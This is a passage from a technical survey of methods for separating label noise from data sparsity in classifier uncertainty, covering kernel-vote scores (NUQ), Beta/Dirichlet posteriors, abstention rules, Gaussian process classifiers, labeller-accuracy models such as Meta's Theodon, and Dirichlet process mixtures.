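where C is a constant that depends on the kernel. In a large sample $N h^d \hat f(x)/C$ is close to the effective number of neighbours n, so the epistemic score is about $1.6\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. With more classes, the aleatoric score is one minus the largest label share, and the epistemic score uses the class with the largest $\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c)$.

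The epistemic score comes from a bound on regret under 0/1 loss. A classifier that follows $\hat p$ picks the worse class only if $\hat p$ and θ are on opposite sides of 0.5. Its regret is then $2|\theta-0.5|$, which can't exceed $2|\hat p-\theta|$. In large samples the error $\hat p-\theta$ is roughly normal with mean zero, so its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.8) times its standard deviation. Multiplying by two gives the formula for the score.

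The method adds little computation. On ImageNet, training the network took 49 hours, while fitting NUQ took 28 minutes. About 20 neighbours were enough on a sample of 75,000 images, because more distant ones have almost no weight. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the vote and the network chose the same class for 97.5% of test images, so the scores are relevant to the network's own predictions.

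However, the embeddings come from a network trained on the same labels. If the network has memorised a wrong label, it may embed that example among examples of the wrong class, where all its neighbours have the same label. The vote would then underestimate the noise.

### Noise raises the epistemic score

The epistemic score contains $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so it depends on label noise as well as on the number of neighbours. The table gives both scores when the estimate of θ is exactly right.

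| Effective neighbours | θ | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

An input with 100 neighbours and coin-toss labels has the same epistemic score as one with 4 neighbours and almost no noise. The scores should match, because noisy labels take more data to average out. Estimating θ with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 labels if θ is 0.5, 36 if it is 0.9 and 4 if it is 0.99. So a correlation between aleatoric and epistemic scores is not in itself evidence that a method has failed to separate them.

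The link matters when a system uses an epistemic score to choose which examples to label next. In *Dirichlet Active Learning*, Miller and Murray (2023) choose examples by the variance of the estimated label probabilities. They prove that their method first explores the separate clusters in the data. Later, if suitably scaled, it can concentrate on regions where several classes are probable. Miller and Murray consider this useful because class boundaries run through such regions, but some of the labels will go to inputs whose labels are noisy.

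How much noise raises epistemic uncertainty also depends on the loss. With log loss, a small error in $\hat p$ causes a regret of about $(\hat p-\theta)^2/(2\theta(1-\theta))$ nats. The average squared error is $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, so the factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ cancels and the expected regret is about $1/(2n)$ nats for any $\theta$. For 100 neighbours this is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits, the figure given earlier for the crowded input.

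With 0/1 loss, the score can be far above the regret it bounds. If θ is 0.5, predicting either class is wrong half the time, so the regret is zero, yet the score with four neighbours is 0.40. If θ is 0.9, four equally weighted neighbours contain two or more negatives 5% of the time, so the expected regret is at most 0.04, while the score is 0.24. The score is therefore better read as twice the typical error in the estimated probability.

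### When a few neighbours all agree

In practice θ is unknown, and NUQ uses $\hat p$ in its place. If an input has 4 neighbours and all of them are positive, $\hat p$ is 1 and both scores are zero, as they would be with 100 positive neighbours. If θ is 0.7, four labels all agree about a quarter of the time. With a single neighbour, $\hat p$ is always 0 or 1, so the epistemic score is zero even though it should be high where data are sparse. The distance to the neighbours doesn't help, because the formula multiplies the density term by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is zero.

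A prior fixes this. Let $k_i$ be a kernel weight between 0 and 1, and count each neighbour as that fraction of a label. Starting from a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior for θ at x is

$$\text{Beta}\Big(a+\sum_i k_i y_i,\;\; b+\sum_i k_i(1-y_i)\Big).$$

For more than two classes, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta, with one weighted count per class. The next table uses a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and neighbours that all have weight 1 and a positive label.

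| Positive neighbours | NUQ epistemic score | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The posterior can also be used in the formulas that split total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. With log loss, the epistemic part is 0.10 bits when four neighbours all agree and 0.006 bits when 100 agree.

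In *Nonparametric Bayesian inference on multivariate exponential families*, Vega-Brown, Doniec and Roy (2014) derived the general form of this update, now known as Bayesian kernel inference. They assume that the training inputs are related only through the new input, and that the label distribution changes by a limited amount between nearby inputs. Of the models that meet these conditions, they choose the one with maximum entropy, which assumes the least beyond them. In this model, each label's likelihood is raised to the power of its kernel weight. For a yes/no label, this gives the fractional counts above. As the prior weight goes to zero, the posterior mean becomes the Nadaraya-Watson estimate.

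Zhao, Qing and Xu (2025) report in *BKP*, which describes a software package for these models, that work on robotic grasping had already used similar counts in 2009. *Efficient learning of smooth probability functions from Bernoulli tests with guarantees* (2018) gave the first convergence proofs for Beta updates that share evidence between inputs. Roboticists also use the Dirichlet version to build labelled three-dimensional maps. *Bayesian Spatial Kernel Smoothing for Scalable Dense Semantic Mapping* (2019) used it to fill gaps in mapped walls from nearby measurements.

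The repair has a drawback, because the prior matters most where data are sparse. With 100 classes and a prior count of 1 for each, four agreeing neighbours raise the probability of their class to only 5/104, or about 5%. For data with one label per input, Zhao and colleagues suggest a total prior count between 0.01 and 0.1. In the two-class case, a total of 0.1 gives four agreeing neighbours a posterior mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the standard deviation under the uniform prior. Their package also offers a prior whose mean is the neighbours' vote. When the neighbours agree, this option brings back the original fault, because the prior adds almost nothing to the count of the missing class.

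The posterior can also be too narrow when θ changes within the neighbourhood. Zhao and colleagues simulated an oscillating probability curve with 30 or 100 training locations and up to 100 trials at each. The 95% intervals contained the true probability 87.1% of the time with 30 locations and 90.9% with 100. A correction that rescales the counts, using the number of trials at nearby locations and the distance to the closest one, raised these figures to 94.1% and 97.6%. These results come from one curve, and Zhao and colleagues say they may not hold for others.

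### A rule for abstaining

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1 and abstaining costs λ. With θ known, the best policy is Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the Bayes risk exceeds λ. Kotelevskii and colleagues estimate the Bayes risk by the aleatoric score and add a margin for error. Their rule predicts only if

$$\min(\hat p,1-\hat p)+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}\le\lambda,$$

where z is 1.64 for a one-sided confidence level of 95%. With λ = 0.2 and $\hat p$ = 0.9, the left side is 0.15 for 100 neighbours and 0.35 for 4, so the rule predicts in the first case and abstains in the second. With four agreeing neighbours it is zero, and the rule predicts however small λ is.

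Kotelevskii and colleagues prove that the rule is consistent, which means that its expected cost at an input approaches the lowest possible cost as the training set grows. The theorem has several conditions:

- The density of training data at the input is above zero.
- The bandwidth shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that $N h^d$, and with it the number of neighbours, grows without limit.
- The label probabilities and the density vary smoothly, with bounded second derivatives, and the kernel is well behaved.
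- Each input has the same label probabilities in use as in training, although some inputs may become more or less common. Such a change is called covariate shift.

Under the theorem's conditions, the neighbours eventually become so numerous that chance agreement stops mattering, so the theorem is consistent with the failure on four agreeing neighbours. It doesn't show that the margin helps, because the margin shrinks to zero as neighbours accumulate and a rule without it has the same limit. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs in regions with no training data.

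A small simulation is more informative about limited data. Kotelevskii and colleagues drew inputs from a normal distribution, let θ follow a smoothed step, and compared the rule with a version that had no margin. The two performed about equally well where data were dense, and the margin helped where data were sparse. At a point with no label noise, the version without the margin did better because it learned the right class quickly, while the rule with the margin kept abstaining.

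### Tests on images and text

Most of the image tests in the NUQ paper check whether the epistemic score is higher for unfamiliar images than for test images like those used in training. The measure is the chance, in percent, that a random unfamiliar image scores above a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50. The table compares NUQ with one minus the highest class probability, an ensemble of five networks, and DDU, which uses only the density of the embeddings.

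| Familiar set | Unfamiliar set | Class probability | Ensemble | DDU | NUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 79.7 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 81.5 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth (synthetic images) | 76.6 | 83.7 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) | 80.4 | 84.4 | 80.1 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O (other classes) | 28.2 | 51.9 | 74.1 | 82.4 |

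On CIFAR-100, NUQ and DDU both fitted one Gaussian to each class and performed almost equally well, which suggests that the label shares in NUQ's formula added little. When NUQ used a Gaussian kernel for the density instead, its results fell to between 84.4 and 88.2. On ImageNet the kernel worked better, and NUQ had a clear lead. Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet embeddings are too irregularly shaped for one Gaussian per class.

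These results are evidence that the score detects sparsity, but they don't show that it separates sparsity from noise, because the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones mainly in where their embeddings lie. The artistic renderings depict ordinary ImageNet classes, so the network may classify one correctly even when its score is high.

The text tests are more like a real decision about abstaining. Kotelevskii and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model on small subsets of three datasets and measured selective risk across all levels of coverage. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

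On SST-2, NUQ clearly beat the highest class probability when training data were scarcest, but the methods performed similarly with 1.5% of the training set (about 1,000 sentences) or more. On MRPC, NUQ was no better than the highest class probability. On CoLA, it was as good or better at every training size, whereas DDU did substantially worse than the highest class probability with 1% of the data (fewer than 100 sentences). NUQ therefore helped only on some tasks, and mostly with very small training sets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the epistemic score. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that rejecting merely ambiguous inputs also lowers selective risk.

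Later assessments are also mixed. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), which includes NUQ among its methods, describes density-based scores as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but useful for selective prediction only in some cases.

### Leaving the labels out

Keller and colleagues measure sparsity without labels for robot control policies, networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Their score compares the embedding of a new situation with those of the training demonstrations, using the variance formula of a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby inputs have correlated outputs. The score is close to 0 when the new embedding is next to a training embedding and close to 1 when it is far from all of them. In simulated household tasks, it did about as well as disagreement between two separately trained policies at ranking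 tasks by failure rate and at choosing new demonstrations. One version computed its scores up to about 50 times faster.

A sparsity score computed without labels can't fall to zero because the neighbours' labels happen to agree, and label noise can't raise it. But it also doesn't measure how much sparsity affects the probability estimates. Four neighbours are enough to estimate a probability of 0.99 fairly well but far too few for one near 0.5, and the score is the same in both cases. Estimating how wrong a system's probabilities may be still requires the labels, preferably with a prior.

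### Bandwidth and dimension

All these estimates depend on the bandwidth. If it is too small, only a few neighbours carry weight and the vote is erratic. If it is too large, a sharp boundary between positives and negatives is mistaken for noise, as it was in the model with a single θ for the whole neighbourhood. If examples are evenly spread and an input is half a bandwidth from such a boundary, 31% of the kernel weight falls on the other side, so the aleatoric score is 0.31 even without label noise.

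Cutting the bandwidth to a quarter reduces that score to 0.02. But the number of neighbours is proportional to $h^d$, so the same cut divides that number by 16 in two dimensions and by about a million in ten. More data can make up for the lost neighbours in low dimensions, but hardly in high ones.

NUQ uses cross-validation to pick the bandwidth that makes the vote most accurate on held-out training examples. Accuracy depends only on which class wins, so two bandwidths can be equally accurate and still give very different probabilities. Zhao and colleagues instead leave out one example at a time and score its predicted probability by squared error or log loss, which fits the purpose better. Keller and colleagues set the bandwidth without labels. In one of their versions, the kernel weight is 0.5 at the typical distance from a training example to its $\sqrt N$-th nearest neighbour (the 100th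 for 10,000 examples). In robot mapping, *Convolutional Bayesian Kernel Inference for 3D Semantic Mapping* (2022) identifies hand-tuned kernels as a weakness of the Dirichlet approach.

A fixed bandwidth preserves the sparsity signal, because isolated inputs have fewer neighbours within it than crowded ones. Widening the bandwidth until every input has the same number of neighbours steadies the vote but removes that signal.

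No single amount of smoothing suits every dataset. In *Probabilistic Label Spreading*, Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) pass each label along a graph that links similar images, including unlabelled ones, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the label spreads. They collected one label for every ten images. On a set of street signs, raising the setting from 0.5 to 0.99 cut the typical error in the estimated label probabilities from 0.19 to 0.09. On CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about fifty human labels each, the error was lowest at 0.9 and rose slightly at 0.99.

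Klees and colleagues also prove that their estimates can become accurate for every image even as the number of labels per image falls towards zero. The number of labels needed grows as $m^{1-1/(2(d+1))}\log m$, where $m$ is the number of images and $d$ is the dimension of the embedding. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, about 10% of a million images need labels if the embedding has two dimensions, but 72% do if it has twenty. This is why they reduce images to a small number of features before spreading labels.

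Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of features. Neighbour methods can still work if the data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions and the network has not mapped unfamiliar inputs onto familiar ones. But with so many features, the factor $h^d$ in NUQ's formula makes the size of the epistemic score very sensitive to the bandwidth $h$. If a rule adds the epistemic score to the aleatoric one, an error in scale can make one of them dominate the sum. Ranking inputs by the epistemic score alone is unaffected at a given bandwidth, because the factor is the same for every input.

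## Gaussian process classifiers

A kernel vote makes a separate estimate for each new input, whereas a Gaussian process uses the same kind of kernel to estimate a whole function at once. It gives a mean and a variance at every input. In a classifier, the variance is high where data are sparse, while label noise keeps the mean close to zero no matter how many labels there are.

### A prior over functions

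A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. For classification, each function f assigns a score to every input. A positive label is almost certain when the score is large and positive, a negative label is almost certain when it is large and negative, and the two are equally likely when it is zero. The scores are called latent because we observe only the labels.

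The kernel sets how similar the scores of two inputs should be. The Gaussian kernel gives their covariance as

$$k(x,x')=v_0\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $v_0$ is the prior variance. The length-scale ℓ has the same role as the bandwidth h in a kernel vote, so the correlation between two scores falls with distance just as a neighbour's weight does.

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 16, and we somehow know f exactly at one input. At a distance d from that input, the remaining variance is

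$$v=16\left(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right).$$

If the latent function has a squared-exponential kernel and a prior variance of 16, and its value is known exactly at one input, its variance is 0 at that input, 3.5 half a length-scale away, 10.1 at one length-scale and 15.7 at two. Beyond three length-scales, the variance is almost back to 16. The mean returns to 0 over the same distance.

With many noisy observations of f, the variance at a new input is

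$$v=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k},$$

where K contains the covariances between training inputs, $\mathbf{k}$ contains those between the training inputs and the new one, and σ² is the noise variance. The formula uses the positions of the training inputs but not the observed values. As Bortolussi (2015) warns in *Computational Statistics Gaussian Processes*, a new observation always reduces the uncertainty at all points, and this includes an observation that contradicts its neighbours. In a classifier the labels do have some effect on v, because a positive label tells us little where f is already large and positive, and more where f is near zero.

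### From latent score to probability

The probit link turns a score into a label probability, θ = Φ(f), where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. This is equivalent to adding a normal error with variance 1 to the score and recording a positive label if the sum is above zero. If our knowledge of f at an input is normal with mean m and variance v, the sum has mean m and variance 1 + v. The predicted probability is therefore

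$$P(\text{positive})=\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

the form that Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) use in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*. Under the square root, the 1 comes from label noise and v comes from not knowing f.

An input with m = 0.5 and v = 0 has a predicted probability of Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69. An input with m = 2 and v = 15 has the same probability, because 2/√16 is also 0.5. At the first input, we know that about 31% of labels will be negative. If the prior variance is 16, the second input could be about 1.7 length-scales from a point where f is known to be 8 and positive labels are certain. Labels at the second input are probably consistent, but we can't be sure which class they belong to.

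| Input | Predicted probability | Chance that θ is between 0.1 and 0.9 | Aleatoric (0/1 loss) | Epistemic (0/1 loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5, v = 0 | 0.69 | 100% | 0.31 | 0 |
| m = 2, v = 15 | 0.69 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.24 |

As with the crowded and isolated inputs, more labels would help only at the second.

The prior variance $v_0$ determines the distribution of θ where there is no data. If $v_0$ is 1, the prior for θ is uniform, and a completely isolated input has 0.25 aleatoric and 0.25 epistemic uncertainty under 0/1 loss, as before. If $v_0$ is 16, most of the prior weight lies near θ = 0 and θ = 1, and the same input has 0.08 aleatoric and 0.42 epistemic. Unlike in NUQ, four positive labels at one input don't reduce the uncertainty to zero. With $v_0$ = 1, exact inference gives θ the posterior Beta(5, 1), the same as the kernel vote with a uniform prior.

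### The cost of approximating the posterior

Exact inference is rarely possible because the posterior for f is not normal. Kuss and Rasmussen compare two normal approximations. Laplace's method centres the approximation on the most probable f. Expectation propagation (EP) adjusts the approximation one label at a time until its mean and variance match those obtained with each label's exact likelihood.

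Kuss and Rasmussen give an example with a single positive label and a prior variance of 25. The exact probability that a second label at the same input is also positive is 0.91. Expectation propagation (EP) gives 0.88. Laplace's method gives 0.77 because the posterior is skewed and its peak lies much closer to zero than its mean. They conclude that Laplace's method makes predictions systematically too cautious. With the same data and prior, a classifier that abstains below 80% confidence would abstain here under Laplace's method but make the prediction under EP.

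### A parameter for wrong labels

The probit link assumes that contradictory labels occur mainly near the boundary between classes, where f is close to zero. It handles accidental labeling errors deep inside one class poorly. If f is 4, a negative label has a probability of about 0.00003, so even one such label strongly favors a fit that bends the function or pulls all the scores toward zero.

Kim and Ghahramani (2008), in *Outlier Robust Gaussian Process Classification*, add a label-error parameter ε, the chance that a label contradicts the sign of the score whatever its size. With the normal error kept in the model, the probability of a recorded positive becomes

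$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\Phi(f),$$

which is the flip formula with ε as the flip rate. If ε is 0.05, the stray negative label has a probability of 0.05 and the function can stay where it is.

Training estimates ε from the data by alternating two steps. EP first computes the posterior for f at every training input, given the current ε. The new ε is then the average posterior probability that f and the recorded label have opposite signs.

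Kim and Ghahramani tested this on a simulated problem in which a circle separates the classes. They trained on 40 points, two of them mislabeled. The test error was 7.1% with ε fixed at zero and 2.4% with ε estimated. They also flipped some training labels in a medical dataset of 215 thyroid cases and averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test halves.

| Training labels flipped | Error, ε = 0 | Error, ε estimated | Error, version chosen by marginal likelihood |
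|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 15% | 8.2% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The extra parameter helped when many labels were wrong and hurt slightly when few were. The standard errors are between 0.4 and 1.4 points, so the thyroid results are only suggestive. The third column of errors comes from choosing between the two models by their marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives the training labels after averaging over all its functions. *Robust Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification* extends the idea to more than two classes, and its method did at least as well as the alternatives even without added label noise.

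The parameter ε captures any disagreement that occurs at a constant rate across inputs, whatever its source. If 5% of labels are typing errors, the right probability for the true class is Φ(m/√(1 + v)), without ε. If 5% of patients have the unexpected outcome, the prediction should include ε, which limits confidence to 95%. The training labels don't show which case applies.

### How much noise the likelihood assumes

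Gaussian process regression has an explicit noise variance, σ². Most classifiers with several classes use the softmax likelihood, which divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of these exponentials over all classes to get the class's probability. This likelihood has no noise parameter, so Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that a Bayesian neural network using it can misstate how noisy the labels are.

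Kapoor and colleagues' main example is CIFAR-10, where label noise is very low. Training on cropped and mirrored copies of the images softens the likelihood further, so the network overstates the label noise and becomes underconfident. Many researchers had found that Bayesian networks predict better if they raise the posterior to a power above one, which makes it narrower than Bayes' rule allows. Kapoor and colleagues explain this as a correction for the overstated noise. They got equally good or better results without the correction by using a likelihood with an adjustable noise level.

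That likelihood comes from Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, who used it to turn classification into regression:

1. Replace each label with a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. The count is 1 + α for the recorded class and α for every other class, where α is a small number.
2. Write the Dirichlet distribution as independent gamma variables, one per class, divided by their sum. Approximate the logarithm of each gamma variable by a normal distribution.
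3. Fit a Gaussian process regression for each class, with the means of these normal distributions as targets and their variances as noise.
4. For a new input, draw scores from the regressions, take exponentials and rescale them to sum to one.

A gamma variable with count c becomes a regression target of $\ln c-\tfrac12\ln(1+1/c)$ with noise variance $\ln(1+1/c)$. With α = 0.01, the recorded class has a target of −0.3 and a variance of 0.7, and each other class has a target of −6.9 and a variance of 4.6. The regression formulas are exact, so the method needs neither Laplace's method nor EP. Milios and colleagues found essentially the same accuracy and quality of uncertainty estimates as ordinary Gaussian process classification, with a fraction of the computation.

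The noise level now depends on α, and a poor choice of α distorts it in the opposite direction. Suppose an input has a very large number of labels, 80% of them positive. With α = 0.01, the average scores give a predicted probability of about 0.90, because the model assumes nearly noise-free labels. With α = 0.1, they give 0.82. Kapoor and colleagues' results on clean photographs support setting the noise level deliberately, but a value that suits CIFAR-10 may cause overconfidence on medical labels.

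### Wiggly function or noisy labels

Kim and Ghahramani point out that a complex enough model may have no outliers, because it can fit every point. They avoided this problem in their tests by fixing the length-scale in advance. When a program estimates the length-scale and the noise level together, a smooth function with a lot of noise and a wiggly function with little noise may fit the same data.

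The usual way to choose these settings is to maximise the marginal likelihood. It rewards a close fit but penalises flexibility, because a model that can produce many datasets gives each a low probability. In the best-known illustration, from *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) fit a Gaussian process regression to seven points and find two peaks in the marginal likelihood. The higher peak has a short length-scale and low noise, and its curve passes close to the points. The lower peak has a long length-scale and high noise, and its curve is an almost straight line that passes among them. Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, describes such peaks as different interpretations of the data.

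In *Gaussian process regression (GPR) with noise-level estimation*, Metzen drew 20 points from a sine curve and added noise with a variance of 0.25. A standard optimiser reached different peaks depending on where it started.

| Peak | Length-scale | Prior variance of the function | Noise variance | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, noisy | 109 | 0.00001 | 0.64 | −23.9 |
| Wiggly, less noisy | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.29 | −21.8 |

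The second peak is closer to the truth, but its marginal likelihood is only about eight times higher. The choice hardly affects the total variance of a prediction far from the data, which is 0.64 under the first solution and 0.70 under the second. However, the first solution attributes all of this variance to noise, while the second attributes 58% to uncertainty about the function. A system that collects data wherever epistemic uncertainty is high would therefore skip those inputs under the first solution and concentrate on them under the second.

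Metzen recommends running the optimiser from several starting points. This helps find the higher peak but doesn't make it much more probable than the other. Averaging both solutions, weighted by their probability, better reflects the uncertainty between them. A prior on the length-scale also helps if someone knows how quickly the label probabilities can change. Labelling the same inputs more than once is the most direct remedy, because it reveals noise whatever the length-scale.

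### Theodon, a model of labellers at Meta

*Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes Theodon, a system that uses up to a few labels per item in this way. Meta deployed it to estimate how much content breaks its rules and how accurate its human labellers are. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of content, so a classifier first scores all items and Meta sends a larger share of the high-scoring ones to people.

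Theodon replaces a single error rate with curves that depend on the classifier's score s. One Gaussian process models θ(s), the probability that an item with score s is a true violation. Each labeller has two more, for the sensitivity ψ(s), the chance of recognising a violation, and the specificity φ(s), the chance of clearing an innocent item. The probability that the labeller records a violation is

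$$\theta(s)\,\psi(s)+(1-\theta(s))(1-\varphi(s)).$$

If 10% of items at some score are violations and both accuracies are 0.8, the labeller will mark 26% of the items, and more than two thirds of those marks will be wrong.

The labels alone do not settle every modelling choice. Swapping the two classes and assuming that every labeller is usually wrong would fit the labels just as well, so Theodon starts from a prior accuracy of 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising the marginal likelihood can produce very unsmooth curves, so they give the length-scale a prior concentrated around 0.1 (the score runs from 0 to 1) and average over its posterior. They acknowledge that such priors can be highly subjective.

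They tested Theodon on two public datasets, one of 4,999 sentences from film reviews and one of 700 songs in ten genres. They trained the models on labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used the true labels only for testing. The next table shows results with three labels per item. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, so lower is better. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

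| Method | Reviews: calibration error | Reviews: ranking | Songs: calibration error | Songs: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.136 | 0.893 | 0.058 | 0.714 |
| Gaussian process for θ, constant accuracies | 0.081 | 0.960 | 0.040 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression for all three curves | 0.073 | 0.964 | 0.047 | 0.828 |
| Theodon | 0.066 | 0.965 | 0.041 | 0.862 |

Most of the gain over majority vote comes from modelling labeller errors and using the classifier's score at all. Theodon's advantage over the best simpler model is small, and on the songs, constant accuracies gave slightly better calibration. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small dataset may not have enough data to estimate separate accuracy curves.

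Theodon's intervals are a stronger argument for Gaussian processes. In simulations based on Meta's data, with 5,000 items, ten labellers and three labels per item, its 95% intervals contained the true curves considerably more often than those from logistic regression. In the film review data, even the busiest annotator had labelled almost no reviews in some score ranges. Theodon's intervals for this annotator's accuracy widened there, while the model with constant accuracies gave a narrow interval everywhere. A deferral rule needs to account for where a person's accuracy is uncertain, since the cases it passes to that person may be unlike most of those they have handled.

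### SNGP and DUE

Theodon works with a single score, but images have thousands of features, and distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. Exact Gaussian processes also become slow on large training sets, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples.

Two neural methods deal with both problems by placing an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network's embedding. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP replaces the kernel with a fixed number of random cosine features whose products approximate it, and approximates the posterior with Laplace's method. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) introduced DUE in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. DUE summarises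 the training data by a small set of learned inducing points and fits a normal approximation to the posterior at those points. Both methods need only one pass through the network per prediction, whereas an ensemble needs one pass per member.

The variance v is useful only if unfamiliar inputs get embeddings far from those of the training data. An ordinary network can discard any difference between inputs that doesn't help it classify the training set, so it may embed an unfamiliar input among familiar ones. This is called feature collapse. SNGP and DUE counter it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input. If the correction multiplies distances by at most c, where c is below 1, the block multiplies them by between 1 − c and 1 + c, so it can't map two different inputs to the same point.

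This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. The guarantee also applies to distances between inputs as the network receives them, which may not match differences in meaning. It gives the embedding some protection against collapse, but v still measures sparsity in the network's representation.

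Liu and colleagues found that SNGP was about as accurate as an ordinary network and better at recognising unfamiliar images. Later comparisons raised doubts about whether the Gaussian process is necessary for this. Mukhoti and colleagues introduced DDU, the density method that NUQ was compared with, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). Like SNGP, DDU uses spectral normalisation, but it fits only one Gaussian distribution per class to the embeddings. It detected unfamiliar images at least as well as SNGP. Postels and colleagues compared a range of such single-pass methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). They confirmed that the methods detect unfamiliar inputs well and scale to realistic vision tasks, but found that their uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated when the images changed gradually. A score can therefore rank inputs by unfamiliarity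 and still be a poor estimate of how often the classifier will be wrong, and a rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining depends on that estimate.

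## Dirichlet process mixtures

A kernel vote and a Gaussian process classifier both divide all of an input's probability among the known classes, even when the input is far from every training example. A Dirichlet process mixture sorts observations into clusters and always reserves some probability for an unseen cluster. This probability measures missing data, and we can compare it directly with the probabilities of the known classes.

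### The seating rule

Statisticians usually explain the Dirichlet process with a restaurant that has unlimited tables. Each customer is an observation and each table is a cluster. After $n$ customers have sat down, the next one joins a table of $n_k$ people with probability $n_k/(n+a)$ and starts a new table with probability $a/(n+a)$. A larger value of $a$, called the concentration, makes new clusters more likely.

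Suppose a = 1 and ten customers sit at tables of 6, 3 and 1. The eleventh joins them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and starts a new table with probability 1/11. On average, 100 customers occupy about 5 tables if a = 1 and about 24 if a = 10. The chance of a new table shrinks as customers arrive but never reaches zero, so *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) uses the process as an example of data in which unseen labels can always appear. The kernel-weighted Dirichlet counts described earlier, by contrast, require a fixed list of classes.

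Each new cluster draws its properties, such as the average features of its members, from a base distribution. *DP-BOA* (2026), which sorts a stream of inputs into known and new categories, gives a formal definition that connects the base distribution to the Beta priors used earlier. If the base distribution gives a range of properties probability p, the share of observations whose clusters fall in that range has the prior Beta(ap, a(1 − p)). With a = 2 and p = 0.5, this prior is uniform.

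### A classifier with room for a new cluster

To build a classifier, we can treat each known class as a cluster and multiply the seating probabilities by how well each cluster explains the input x:

$$P(\text{class }k\mid x)\propto n_k\,p(x\mid\text{class }k),\qquad P(\text{new}\mid x)\propto a\,p(x\mid\text{new}).$$

The density p(x | new) is an average over all the clusters that the base distribution could produce.

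Suppose there is one feature, and classes A and B have 50 training examples each. Their means are 0 and 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The base distribution for cluster means is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 10, and a = 1. If we ignore the small error in the estimated class means, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Input | Class A | Class B | New cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
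| 0 (centre of A) | 99.8% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 2 (midway) | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.7% |
| 9 (far from both) | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

For an input at 2, each known class has a weight of 50 × 0.054 = 2.7 and the new cluster has 0.04. The near tie comes from overlap between the classes, and more examples of the same kind would not break it. For an input at 9, class B has a weight of 0.00007 and the new cluster has 0.03, so the main problem is a lack of nearby data. A classifier forced to choose between A and B would be almost certain of B, because the input is more than a trillion times as probable under B as under A.

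This version does not model wrong labels separately, so a mislabelled example shifts the mean of its recorded class and widens that class's spread. Another version finds clusters from the features and labels together and gives each cluster its own label probability θ. If the prior on θ is uniform, the crowded input's neighbours form one cluster, and the isolated input starts a new one, then both inputs have the same posteriors as before.

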